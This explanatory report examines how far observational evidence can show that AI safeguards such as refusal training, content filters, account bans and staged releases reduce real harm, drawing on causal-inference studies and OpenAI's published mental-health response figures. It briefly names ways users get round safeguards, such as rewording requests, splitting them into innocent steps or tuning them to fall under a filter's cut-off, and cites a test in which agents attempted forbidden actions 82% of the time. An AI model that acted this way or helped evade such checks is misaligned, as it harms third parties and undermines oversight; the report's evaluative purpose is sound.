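# What observational data can and cannot show about deployed AI safety mitigations

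## What would it mean for a safeguard to have reduced harm?

Companies that offer AI chatbots, image generators and agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) use measures called safeguards, or mitigations, meant to limit the harm these products can do. These harms include fraud committed with a chatbot's help, sexual images of people who never agreed to them, self-harm by vulnerable users and attacks on computer networks. Companies and regulators often announce that a safeguard has worked. That is a claim about cause and effect, so testing it requires comparing the harm that occurred with the harm that would have occurred without the safeguard.

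An experiment gives the cleanest comparison because chance decides who gets the safeguard. Most evidence about safeguards already in use is observational, meaning that nobody assigned the safeguard at random. It comes from sources such as usage logs, incident reports, hospital admissions and surveys. These data can support conclusions about cause, but only with assumptions that the data often cannot confirm.

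### The main safeguards and where they act

Refusal training changes the model itself, teaching it to decline harmful requests or answer them safely. Developers typically give the model examples of good refusals to imitate, then reward the answers that human raters prefer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that this training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capabilities in place. A few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo it, and a reworded request can get round it. The training can also make the model refuse harmless requests, such as ordinary medical questions.

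A content filter is a classifier, separate from the model, that scores what the user types or what the model writes and blocks, reroutes or flags anything above a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more harmful material but also more harmless material. Users can defeat some filters by splitting a request into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts.

Account bans act on the person. A company watches for signs of malicious use and closes the account responsible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written with guidance from over 100 experts, notes that some misuse is hard to detect this way and that enforcement can hinder legitimate safety research. A banned user may also open a new account. Age protections also act on people, but not as a punishment. The company asks for, checks or estimates a user's age, and gives minors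 a more restricted product or none at all.

In a staged release, the developer gives a model to selected users first and to everyone else later, or never. *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), describes a recent case in which OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, so that assessors could examine its capabilities. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July 2026.

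Developers usually stack these measures because one layer may catch what another misses. This is sensible, but it makes evaluation harder. If a company retrains its model, tightens its filter and adds age checks in the same month, evaluators cannot tell from a later fall in harm alone which change caused it.

### From a better answer to less harm

A safeguard can reduce harm only through a series of steps. It changes what the model produces or who can use it, the output affects what the user does, and the user's action may or may not harm someone. An improvement at one step may not lead to an improvement at the next.

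Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for a fraudulent message. The model helps 500 of them, and 25 of those then defraud somebody. A new filter cuts the number helped from 500 to 100, a drop of 80%. If the 25 fraudsters were no more persistent than anyone else, about five would still get help. But people with a victim in mind tend to try again after a refusal that would make a merely curious person leave. If 20 of the 25 get through on a later attempt, frauds fall by only 20%. If the other five write the message themselves or use another company's model, frauds do not fall at all.

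A filter that stops very few answers may still prevent a great deal of harm if those few are the dangerous ones. Refusals can also cause harm, for example if a person in distress gets a curt refusal and stops looking for help.

In tests, AI agents can attempt forbidden actions much more often than they complete them. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) measures the two rates separately. In one demanding condition, Meta's Llama 3.1 model attempted violations at a rate of 82%, but outside controls blocked half of these, so the rate of completed violations was 41%. Counting every attempt as a completed violation would have doubled the estimate. A training method that halved the attempts might not reduce completed violations at all, if it removed only attempts that the controls would have blocked anyway. Both rates also come from a test environment,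 where even completed violations harm no one.

Even the first link, from a safeguard to the model's answers, is hard to measure in a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as unsafe medical advice, though their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. So a good test result does not guarantee good answers in use, which are themselves still two links away from less harm. The reductions that OpenAI has published for sensitive conversations, for instance, concern the model's answers rather than harm to users.

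### The comparison with what did not happen

Statisticians make the missing comparison explicit by giving each person two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the harm a person would suffer over some period with the safeguard in place, and Y(0) is the harm the same person would suffer over that period without it. The safeguard's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which is negative when the safeguard prevents harm. Only one of the two outcomes happens, so for someone who had the safeguard, Y(0) is the counterfactual, and no log or survey contains it.

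A common definition of harm makes the same kind of comparison. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) sets out this definition, the counterfactual comparative account, under which a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. By that standard, a chatbot's help harmed a fraud victim only if, without it, the fraud would have failed or nobody would have tried it. An evaluator can avoid deciding this for each case by defining Y as all the fraud a person suffers, whatever tool the fraudster used.

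Since nobody can observe individual effects, researchers estimate averages. The usual target for a safeguard already in use is the average effect on the treated, which is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) among the people who actually had it. Let D = 1 mark those people and D = 0 everyone else, and let E stand for an average. The difference in harm that an analyst can see between the two groups then splits into two parts:

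E[Y | D=1] − E[Y | D=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D=1] + (E[Y(0) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0])

The first term on the right is the average effect on the treated. The term in round brackets is the gap that would have existed between the groups if nobody had had the safeguard. Whenever that gap is not zero, the visible difference does not equal that average effect. This problem is called confounding, and it occurs when the groups or periods being compared differ in some other way that affects harm, and the analyst mistakes that difference for the safeguard's effect. Selection is a frequent cause, because whether people have a safeguard often depends on how much harm they would have met without it.

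Suppose a company puts a stricter filter on accounts it finds suspicious. Without the filter, 1,000 such accounts would produce 50 harmful incidents a year, and with it they produce 30. A thousand ordinary accounts produce five. The filter prevents 20 incidents, but the filtered accounts still produce 25 more than the ordinary ones, so a careless analyst would conclude that filtering causes harm. In the formula, 25 = −20 + 45, where −20 is the filter's effect and 45 is the difference between the two groups without it. Comparing children with and without optional parental controls probably misleads in the opposite direction, because parents who switch the controls on are likely to be more watchful, and their children might have come to less harm even without them.

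Random assignment removes the bracketed term. If accounts are given the filter by coin toss, both groups will have about the same mix of suspicious and ordinary accounts, and of every other trait, including those nobody thought to record. The two groups would then have had the same harm on average without the filter, so any difference beyond chance is the filter's effect. Statistical adjustment of observational data is meant to imitate this, but it can correct only for differences that someone measured. Researchers can test how well it works by comparing adjusted estimates with the results of a randomised experiment. The findings have been disappointing since the economist Robert LaLonde made this comparison for a job-training programme in 1986.

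Even a randomised experiment may need millions of users to distinguish a real effect from chance, because severe harms are rare. The simple notation also assumes that each person's harm depends only on whether that person had the safeguard. This assumption fails for fraud and intimate images, because the victim is usually not the user. An experimenter can randomise users to learn how the safeguard affects their behaviour, but needs a different design, perhaps one that randomises whole regions, to learn how it affects their victims.

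### Why "harm fell by 30%" is an unfinished sentence

An estimand is the exact quantity a study is designed to estimate. To state one, a company has to specify whose harm it means, what kind of harm, on which product, over what period, and compared with what. "Harm fell by 30%" specifies none of these. It could refer to harm to users or to third parties, in total or per user, among teenagers on one app or adults on every app. The fall could be measured against last year, a rival product, or an estimate of this year without the safeguard, and only the last comparison is by definition the safeguard's effect.

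Whether a safeguard has reduced harm depends heavily on the comparison. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot has 100 million users and no filter in its first year. In the second year, the company adds a filter and the number of users doubles.

| | Year 1, no filter | Year 2, with the filter | Year 2, if there had been no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 200 million | 200 million |
| Harmful incidents per million users | 10 | 7 | 10 |
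| Total incidents | 1,000 | 1,400 | 2,000 |

Harm rose by 40%, so a newspaper that compares only the first two columns will report that the filter failed, even though it prevented 600 incidents. This kind of growth in usage is realistic. Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more, and by July 2026 UN News (2026) was reporting over one billion weekly users of conversational AI, though the two figures may not count quite the same thing.

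Reporting the rate per user, which fell by 30%, would not show whether the filter reduced harm, because the third column, the number of incidents expected without the filter, is an assumption. Suppose the newcomers were more cautious than the early adopters and would have had four incidents per million users without the filter. The second year would then have brought 1,000 incidents among the old users and 400 among the new, for a total of 1,400, which is exactly the number that occurred. On that assumption the filter prevented no incidents, and the rate per user still fell by 30%. The first two columns are the same under either assumption, so counting incidents more carefully cannot show which is right. That takes evidence about the third column, such as how similar newcomers fared without the filter.

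People debating policy on open-weight models, which anyone can download, already use this kind of counterfactual reasoning. Bengio and colleagues describe judging the release of such a model by its "marginal risk", meaning how much it adds to the risk society already faces from existing models and other technologies. They add that this is complex in practice, and that small increases can accumulate. Estimating a safeguard's benefit requires the same kind of comparison, between the harm that occurs with the safeguard and the harm that would have occurred without it.

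### How uncertain the official assessments are

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to an agreed international judgment on these questions, and it is cautious about safeguards. In its second key update, published in November, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that it is "often uncertain how effective current measures are at preventing harms". They attribute this partly to the speed of development, which makes it hard to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions and to collect systematic data on them. Attackers change their methods in the meantime. They also cite a shortage of shared metrics and evaluation methods.

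In the full report of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues name "limited evidence on how effective safeguards are across diverse real-world uses" as a key challenge for policymakers. They also say evidence is lacking on how far emerging risks can be mitigated in real-world contexts. Yet the same report calls content filters a "very effective" way to reduce accidental harms and misuse risks. The two judgments are compatible if "effective" refers mainly to how well filters catch harmful text, and the uncertainty is about the effects of catching it. The report does not spell this out, and a reader who saw only the sentence about filters would be too confident in them.

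Industry practice helps explain why the evidence is thin. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who test how accurately a classifier sorts requests, hire outside teams to attack the safeguards, and track how often interventions succeed after launch. Some have begun to model the remaining risk against an "unmitigated baseline". A counterfactual baseline is the right idea, but the Forum lists only data on how robust the safeguards are and experts' estimates of how many adversaries there are and how hard they will try as inputs for such models, and not recorded harm. An OECD analysis that Bengio and colleagues cite in the November update looked at 20 organisations reporting under the Hiroshima AI Process, an international transparency scheme, and found that few systematically checked whether their documented controls corresponded to real-world outcomes.

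None of this shows that safeguards fail. A safeguard can prevent a great deal of harm even if nobody has estimated how much, and waiting for proof is risky. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in its July 2026 *Preliminary Report* to the United Nations that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities, and that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it only when it is too late to act on it. This is a reason to adopt a plausible safeguard before anyone has measured its effect, but it doesn't support a company's claim to have already measured that effect.

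## How often do estimates made without randomisation match experiments?

Researchers test a non-randomised method by applying it to a programme that has already been evaluated in a randomised experiment. They replace the experiment's control group with people from another source and analyse the data as if no experiment had taken place. Evaluators call this a within-study comparison. Both analyses use the same treated people and the same outcome, so if the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the usual reason is that the replacement group was a poor guide to what would have happened to the treated people without the programme.

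### The job-training experiment

*Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) is the best-known test of this kind. It used the National Supported Work Demonstration, a US programme of the mid-1970s for people with very poor job prospects: women on long-term welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high school dropouts. The programme guaranteed each participant a job for 9 to 18 months, in a small crew that met often with a counsellor. Its operators chose participants at random from the qualified applicants, and the rest got no help from the programme.

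In 1978, men who had been through the programme earned $5,976 on average (all amounts are in 1982 dollars) and men in the control group earned $5,090, so the programme raised men's earnings by $886. For women, LaLonde compared earnings from 1979, and the gain was $851. These benchmarks are not exact. The women's figure has a standard error of $307, so the true gain could plausibly have been from about $250 to $1,450.

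LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS). The men in the main PSID group earned an average of $21,542 in 1978. Comparing the trainees with them makes training seem to have lowered annual earnings by about $15,600. With the main CPS group, the apparent loss is about $8,900.

The survey comparisons went wrong because the survey men already differed from the trainees before the training. In 1975, the trainees and the randomised controls both earned about $3,000, while the CPS men earned about $14,000 and the PSID men about $19,000. The survey men were also roughly ten years older and far more likely to be married. The experiment shows what the trainees would have earned without the programme, so we can calculate the confounding. The difference in later earnings between the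 trainees and the PSID men is −$15,566, which is the true effect of +$886 plus a gap of −$16,452 that would have existed if nobody had been trained.

Economists would not have relied on the raw comparison alone, so LaLonde applied the standard adjustments of the time. The estimates for women depended heavily on which adjustment he used.

| Method | Randomised controls | PSID women | CPS women |
|---|---|---|---|
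| Difference in 1979 earnings | $851 | −$3,357 | −$3,363 |
| The same, adjusted for age, schooling and race | $861 | −$2,143 | −$2,650 |
| Difference in earnings growth, 1975 to 1979 | $833 | $3,097 | $3,578 |
| Adjusted for earlier earnings and other traits, except welfare status | $854 | $1,664 | $536 |

Every method gives nearly the same estimate with randomised controls, but when the controls are women from the survey, the estimates range from a loss of about $3,400 to a gain of about $3,600.

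The row on earnings growth uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another and so removes any fixed gap between them. It failed here because the gap changed. The programme admitted only women who were out of work, and many of them would have found jobs anyway. The control women's earnings rose by $2,942 between 1975 and 1979 without the programme, while the PSID women's rose by only $713. An analyst with only the survey data for comparison would have credited the training with a rise in earnings that would mostly have happened without it.

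Picking survey members who looked more like the trainees helped, but not reliably. LaLonde selected a small PSID group of men who had been out of work and a CPS group of poor, unemployed men. Their average earnings in 1975 were $2,611 and $2,729, close to the trainees' $3,066. But in 1978 the trainees earned $697 more than the PSID group and $1,301 less than the CPS group. Without the experiment, an analyst would have had little reason to prefer one estimate to the other.

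Imbens and Xu (2025) recount in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* that LaLonde also tried more elaborate models, which represented the decision to join the programme as well as earnings. Their estimates came somewhat closer to the benchmarks but were imprecise and varied widely, and tests of statistical fit did little to identify the good ones. LaLonde warned policymakers that the available evaluations of training programmes might contain "large and unknown biases".

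### What adjustment has to assume

Economists can now state exactly what such an adjustment requires. As before, let D = 1 mark the people who got the programme and Y(0) be the outcome a person would have without it. Let X stand for everything the analyst has recorded about a person beforehand, such as age, schooling and past earnings. To estimate the average effect on the treated, the analyst needs two conditions:

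Unconfoundedness: D ⊥ Y(0) | X

Overlap: Pr(D = 1 | X) < 1

Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who got the programme would have fared no differently without it from those who did not get it. Within such a group, treatment is as good as random. Overlap means that no combination of characteristics guarantees treatment, so every kind of treated person has some untreated counterparts. When both conditions hold, the data can supply the missing average:

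E[Y(0) | D=1] = E{ E[Y | D=0, X] | D=1 }

The analyst finds the average outcome of untreated people at each value of X, then weights those averages by how common each value is among the treated. The effect is the treated group's average outcome minus this weighted average.

When people are compared on many characteristics, hardly any two match on all of them. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin showed in 1983 that, if unconfoundedness holds, it is enough to compare people with the same propensity score, the probability that someone with those characteristics gets the programme, e(X) = Pr(D = 1 | X). This makes matching practical, but the score adds no information beyond X, so if X leaves out a person's motivation, the score does too.

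An analyst can check overlap by comparing the propensity scores of the two groups. Unconfoundedness can't be tested directly, because it concerns outcomes that never happened. The analyst can get indirect evidence from a placebo test, which estimates an effect where none can exist, such as the effect of training on earnings in a year before the training began. If the adjusted estimate is far from zero, the adjustment has not removed every difference between the groups.

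### The dispute over LaLonde's data

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba used LaLonde's data on men to argue that better methods could solve the problem. They kept only the men with records of 1974 earnings, which left 185 trainees, or 62% of the original group, and used propensity scores to discard survey members who resembled no trainee. The experimental benchmark for this subsample was $1,794, and their estimates came close to it. They attributed this to comparing the trainees only with comparable people.

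Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd replied, in papers published in 2001 and 2005, that the newer methods still missed the benchmark on LaLonde's original sample of men.

Imbens and Xu reanalysed the same data with a range of modern methods, several based on machine learning. With the CPS men as the comparison group, the raw difference was −$8,497, but every adjusted estimate was positive and several were near $1,794. When they trimmed the sample to 164 trainees and 164 similar CPS men, the estimates moved closer together, around a new benchmark of $1,911. These results support Dehejia and Wahba. The adjusted estimates were worse with the PSID men, ranging from $4 to $2,420 in the full sample. After trimming to 80 pairs, they were all negative, against a benchmark of +$306, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance. Most of the modern estimates were also negative in LaLonde's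 original male sample, as Smith and Todd had found.

Once two groups overlap, the choice of method matters much less, but methods that all rely on unconfoundedness can all be wrong together. The placebo tests suggest this is a real danger here. Imbens and Xu estimated the programme's effect on 1975 earnings, which it could not have influenced. The experimental data gave an estimate near zero, but every method gave a large negative estimate on the survey data, even after trimming and even with the CPS men, for whom the main estimates had looked good.

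A failed placebo test does not prove that the main estimate is wrong. The test has to leave out 1975 earnings, which the main analysis adjusts for, and that omission may explain the failure. But the failure removes a reason to trust the estimate, and researchers ordinarily have no experiment to check it against. Imbens and Xu suspect that the close match in the CPS data has given researchers false confidence. Their estimates from the full CPS data support this suspicion, because the average effect was about right but many of the effects for different kinds of trainee were not. The estimates for different kinds of trainee ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the experiment.

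Observational estimates can also pass placebo tests convincingly. Imbens and Xu give the example of a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, which researchers used to study how prize size affected later earnings. The survey covered six years of earnings before the win, enough both to adjust for differences between players and to test whether the adjustment had worked.

### Two tests on digital products

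The job-training samples are small and the records sparse. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested whether estimates made without randomisation are more accurate at Facebook, which has far more data on its users. It used 563 advertising experiments, some of which included several campaigns, for a total of 663 comparisons between a test group and a control group. Counting each outcome separately, such as page views or purchases, gave 1,673 experimental results to match. The median comparison involved about 7.4 million users, and the researchers could adjust for more than 5,000 characteristics.

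In each experiment, Facebook withheld the ad from a random control group. Users in the test group could see it, but typically about a quarter never did. Gordon and colleagues ignored the control group and compared test-group users who saw the ad with those who did not, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to. They adjusted for differences between these users with propensity score matching and, separately, with double machine learning, which uses flexible models to predict both who sees the ad and who buys, then combines the predictions in a way that limits the effect of errors in either. They expressed the results as lift, meaning the extra actions caused by the ad as a percentage of the actions the same users would have taken without it.

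| Outcome | True lift | Estimate from matching | Estimate from double machine learning | Typical error of double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% | 115 points |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% | 103 points |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 64% | 24% | 57 points |

All figures are medians, and errors are in percentage points, ignoring direction. Another abstract of Gordon and colleagues' work gives errors of 115, 107 and 62 points, against lifts of 28%, 19% and 6%, but the discrepancy makes no practical difference. Even the better method's error for purchases was typically more than ten times the size of the effect.

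Double machine learning beat the raw comparison in about four cases out of five, but it could not remove enough of the selection bias, which had two sources. People who spend more time online see more ads and also buy more, whether or not they see the ads. Facebook's delivery system also favours users it predicts will respond, and it makes new predictions in every ad auction, using details that the company does not normally keep. The researchers therefore attribute the failure more to missing data than to weak models, although they had better data than almost any outside evaluator could expect. Gordon and colleagues disclose that Moakler works for Meta, Facebook's owner, and that the other two became part-time employees to get access.

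*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) reports a more encouraging case that also more closely resembles the release of a safeguard. In December 2022, Microsoft turned on a new Windows feature for a random subset of one group of devices. In a second, very similar group, users could turn the feature on themselves, and 4.5% had done so. Young and Dillon compared these users with the rest of their group, adjusted for recorded characteristics, and checked the result against the random rollout.

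The study used two measures of device performance. One was a general measure that the feature was not designed to change. People who opted in used their devices more, which distorted the raw comparison, but after trimming and adjustment all five methods gave estimates consistent with the experiment. The other measure was the outcome the feature was built to reduce. The best estimates were that its probability fell by 54%, but the true fall was 43%. Adjustment barely changed the raw difference, probably because the recorded characteristics predicted this outcome hardly better than chance. The standard set of user and device characteristics used by Microsoft's analysts worked well for general performance but seems to have left out whatever drove this outcome.

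The estimate overstated the feature's effect by about a quarter overall and exaggerated it in every group of devices, but it had the right sign and correctly ranked the groups by how strongly the feature affected them. That could be enough for deciding where to deploy a feature first, but it would be a poor basis for weighing the feature's benefits against its drawbacks.

More worryingly, a common check missed the problem. Young and Dillon ran a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to bring an estimate down to zero. The confounder would have to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both the outcome and the use of the feature for the biased estimate, but only 1.3% for the accurate one. The biased estimate therefore looked solid and the accurate one fragile, because the effect on the targeted outcome was so large that even a large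 error left the estimate far from zero. A sensitivity analysis of this kind can support the claim that a feature had an effect, but it gives little assurance about the size of that effect.

### How particular designs have fared

Individual tests can be unlucky or badly chosen, so it helps to look at many together. Zurovac, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs*, pooled 39 within-study comparisons. They sorted the observational estimates by whether they used a pretest (a measure of the outcome from before the programme), a local comparison group (such as people in the same labour market or school district) and a fairly rich set of other characteristics. They measured bias in standard deviations of the outcome and treated anything below 0.10 as tolerable. An error of 0.10 is like mistaking a pupil at the median for one at the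 54th percentile.

| What the observational study used | Average bias | Spread of bias (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | −0.34 | 0.55 |
| Rich characteristics only | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Local comparison group only | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Pretest only | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| All three | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The spread of the bias matters as much as its average. Studies with only a pretest had no bias on average, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but a single study could still be far off. With all three ingredients, both the average and the spread were small. It is less certain that the next study will do as well. For bias in each main outcome, Zurovac and colleagues put the chance of a tolerable error in the best design at 69% or 99%, depending on the statistical model. The lower figure comes from a model that allows for more kinds of uncertainty.

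These averages warrant caution. Of the 39 comparisons, 24 concerned academic achievement. The figures for different designs came from different studies, though a later analysis of six comparisons that each tried every design reached similar conclusions. The 39 comparisons also drew on only 25 experiments, so there were fewer than 39 independent tests. In a separate search limited to school education, *Lurking Inferential Monsters?* (2019) found only seven interventions with a suitable comparison, some of which researchers had analysed several times.

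Regression discontinuity has the best record of matching experiments. It applies when a score decides who gets a programme, and it compares people just above the cut-off with people just below. In *The Internal and External Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design*, Chaplin, Cook and colleagues (2018) collected 15 studies that compared it with an experiment at the same cut-off. The average bias was below 0.01 standard deviations and, after a statistical correction that pulls noisy results towards the average, each study's own bias was below 0.07. This good record makes sense because the analyst knows exactly how people came to be treated. However, the estimate holds only for people near the cut-off and is less precise than an experiment's, as Cook, Shadish and Wong (2008) point out in *Three Conditions under Which Experiments and Observational Studies Produce Comparable Causal Estimates*.

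There is good evidence for interrupted time series, which project an earlier trend past the date of a change, when they include a comparison group. A companion meta-analysis by Coopersmith and colleagues covered 12 studies of this kind and found an average bias of less than 0.05 standard deviations. That result is little evidence about a series with no comparison group, which is all an analyst has when a company changes a product for everyone at once.

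Zurovac and colleagues give no separate average for difference-in-differences. Their pretest results are the nearest substitute, since the method depends on measuring the outcome before the programme. These results suggest that bias is small on average, with a risk of sizeable error in any one study. For the women in LaLonde's study, difference-in-differences gave an estimate more than three times the true gain.

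Some of the differences between observational and experimental estimates may not be bias. *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (2017) notes that the two kinds of study often differ in other respects. For example, people who choose a programme may benefit from it more than people assigned to it by a researcher, in which case the studies are estimating different effects. Some researchers deal with this by randomly assigning people either to an experiment or to a free choice between the same options. One such study concluded that "the choice of covariates made all the difference" and that the method of analysis made none. Young and Dillon found that method can also matter, because poorly tuned machine-learning models left as much bias as no adjustment. But tuning did not help on their targeted outcome, for which the records lacked the right information.

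### Which lessons carry over to AI safeguards

An estimate made without randomisation is unreliable when the groups already differ by much more than the programme's effect. In the advertising study, the true effects on purchases were small, and users who saw the ads were very different from users who did not. The same is probably true of safeguards when the outcome is harm, because companies aim their strictest measures at the riskiest accounts, and the effect on harm may be modest even where the effect on the model's answers is large. With the same bias, a comparison of answers might still give the right direction for the effect, as it did for Windows, but a comparison of harm could easily give the wrong one.

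Measurements from before a safeguard began should be as useful to an AI company as they were in studies of job training, and several periods are better than one. They can mislead, though, if they come from an unusual period. The women in LaLonde's study joined job training when their earnings were unusually low. Similarly, an AI company tends to act against accounts when abuse is unusually high, and some of that abuse would have died down anyway. Comparing those accounts before and after would then exaggerate the safeguard's effect, even with ordinary accounts as a comparison group.

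Unlike the people who evaluated job training, AI companies often know exactly how a safeguard's targets were chosen, because their own software chose them. A company that keeps the scores and other inputs behind each decision can adjust for the real causes of selection, which Facebook's records did not allow. But if a filter catches every account with a risk score above 0.8, then Pr(D = 1 | X) = 1 for those accounts, and overlap fails completely because no unfiltered account has a score that high. Matching cannot help, so the company has to compare accounts just above and just below the cut-off or exempt some accounts from the filter at random. Retraining a model for all users on the same day creates the same problem for every user.

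Other conditions behind the good results are also missing. The trainees did not try to defeat the programme, but some people do try to defeat the safeguards that target them, which affects the evidence as well as the harm. They learn to look like ordinary users, so an analyst who matches accounts on recorded behaviour may pair a disguised fraudster with an innocent customer. They can reword a request until it scores just under a filter's cut-off, which would spoil the comparison that makes regression discontinuity reliable. They also change their methods, so an estimate or a within-study comparison that was right in March could be wrong by September.

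The yardstick of 0.10 standard deviations also doesn't carry over to rare harms. If 10 users in every million suffer some serious harm in a year, the standard deviation of that outcome is about 0.0032. An error of 0.10 standard deviations is then about 316 cases per million, more than 30 times the total harm. Even an error of 0.01 standard deviations, the figure that makes regression discontinuity look accurate, would be about three times the total. Actual errors may be smaller, since bias need not grow in proportion to the standard deviation, but a design's good record on test scores or earnings doesn't show that its error will be small compared with a rare harm.

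Finally, one trainee's place in the programme probably had little effect on the survey members' earnings. A safeguard may affect its comparison group more. If a fraudster whose account is filtered moves to an unfiltered one, harm rises among the unfiltered accounts used for comparison, and the filter looks more effective than it is.

A company could test how accurate observational estimates are for its own product by copying Microsoft's double release. It would switch a safeguard on at random for some users, let others choose whether to use it, and measure how much the adjusted estimate from the second group differs from the experimental result. The Windows results suggest doing this separately for each harm of interest, because the same records and methods matched the experiment on one outcome but not the other.

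## What do companies' published safety figures measure?

Companies' published safety figures tend to describe the model's answers, because it is far easier to grade those than to find out what users do next. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) gives some of the most detailed figures. It reports that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, cut responses that fell short of OpenAI's "desired behavior" by 65% to 80%. OpenAI launched the update on 3 October 2025. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal answers, rating the model's answers or giving advice.

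### Three measurements of one update

The update concerned three categories of conversation: those with signs of psychosis or mania, of self-harm or suicide, and of unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot. For each category, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to good and bad answers. An answer counts as undesired if it does not fully comply with the guide, and the undesired-response rate is the share of answers in that category that are undesired.

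| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired responses in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall in undesired responses in clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Compliant answers on a hard automated test, August's GPT-5 and October's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% (677 answers) | 27%, then 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (630 answers) | 77%, then 91% |
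| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (507 answers) | 50%, then 97% |

For real use, OpenAI published only the percentage falls in the rates of undesired answers, not the rates themselves. A 65% fall could take the rate from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 per million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each of them got one answer, the fall from 20% would mean 195 fewer undesired answers per million users, and the fall from 1% would mean about 10 fewer. The rate also counts a clumsy sentence the same as dangerous advice if both break the guide, so readers cannot tell which became rarer.

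Changes other than the retrained model may account for some of the fall. OpenAI had also widened access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks. Its figure for suicide and self-harm covers a period in which it rolled out "additional safeguards" along with the new model.

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model than August's GPT-5, so the 39% and the 65% measure different things. The clinicians also agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of answers. Disagreement like this can make a real improvement look smaller. Suppose each clinician misjudges 15% of answers at random. Two of them will then agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of answers, in the middle of OpenAI's range. If the true share of undesired answers fell from 40% to 10%, these clinicians would record a fall from 43% to 22%, a reduction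 of 49% instead of the true 75%.

Non-random errors could have the opposite effect. Some of the clinicians who advised OpenAI wrote ideal answers and some rated the model's answers. OpenAI does not say whether any did both, or whether raters knew which model had produced an answer. A rater who had helped define a good answer might favour the model trained to give it.

The rise from 27% to 92% comes from more than 1,000 difficult conversations that OpenAI graded with other language models. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built the test around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A test built this way favours the newer model. If two models each failed on a different 10 of 100 kinds of conversation, a test made only from the older model's failures would score the older model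 at 0% and the newer one at 100%, even though the two are equally reliable.

OpenAI's other results suggest that the choice of test mattered. On the 11 content tests it already used, scores changed by −1 to +13 percentage points. On the two new tests, scores rose by 65 points for mental health and 47 points for emotional reliance. Part of this difference probably reflects real progress, since these were the problems OpenAI was trying to fix.

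None of these figures measures what happened to users, such as whether anyone hurt themselves, called a hotline or saw a doctor.

### How a detector can change the rate

To calculate a rate from real traffic, a company first has to find the relevant conversations, usually with a classifier. The classifier's recall is the share of relevant conversations that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged conversations that are relevant. High precision is difficult to achieve when relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates that about 1 message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that caught all of these and wrongly flagged just 1 in 1,000 of the other messages would flag 100 messages correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly per million, for a precision of about 9%.

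False alarms affect the undesired-response rate because they are counted in its denominator. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users are at risk, as in OpenAI's estimate for suicide, and that a detector finds 1,350 of them but wrongly flags 1,000 other users. Suppose also that the model gives a bad answer to 10% of the at-risk users the detector finds, and to none of the wrongly flagged users, who may be novelists or students.

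| | Original detector | Retuned detector | Original detector, half as many users at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk users found | 1,350 | 1,350 | 675 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 57% | 31% | 40% |
| Bad answers | 135 | 135 | about 68 |
| Measured undesired-response rate | 5.7% | 3.1% | 4.0% |

Retuning the detector cuts the measured rate by 46%, although the model is the same and just as many people get bad answers. The arithmetic is simple:

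measured rate = b × P + f × (1 − P)

Here P is the detector's precision, b is the rate of bad answers among true cases, and f is the rate among false alarms. When f is zero, the measured rate is b × P, so a drop in precision lowers it just as an improvement in the model would. About 5,400 false alarms would be enough to cut the measured rate by 65%.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI changed its detector between the two measurements, and a careful team would apply the same detector and grading rules to traffic from both periods. But outsiders cannot check this, because OpenAI's footnote on the trade-off between precision and recall gives no figure for either. Even with the same detector, the rate can change when the model does not. In the last column of the table, the detector and model stay the same but fewer users are at risk, so false alarms make up more of the total and the rate falls by 30%.

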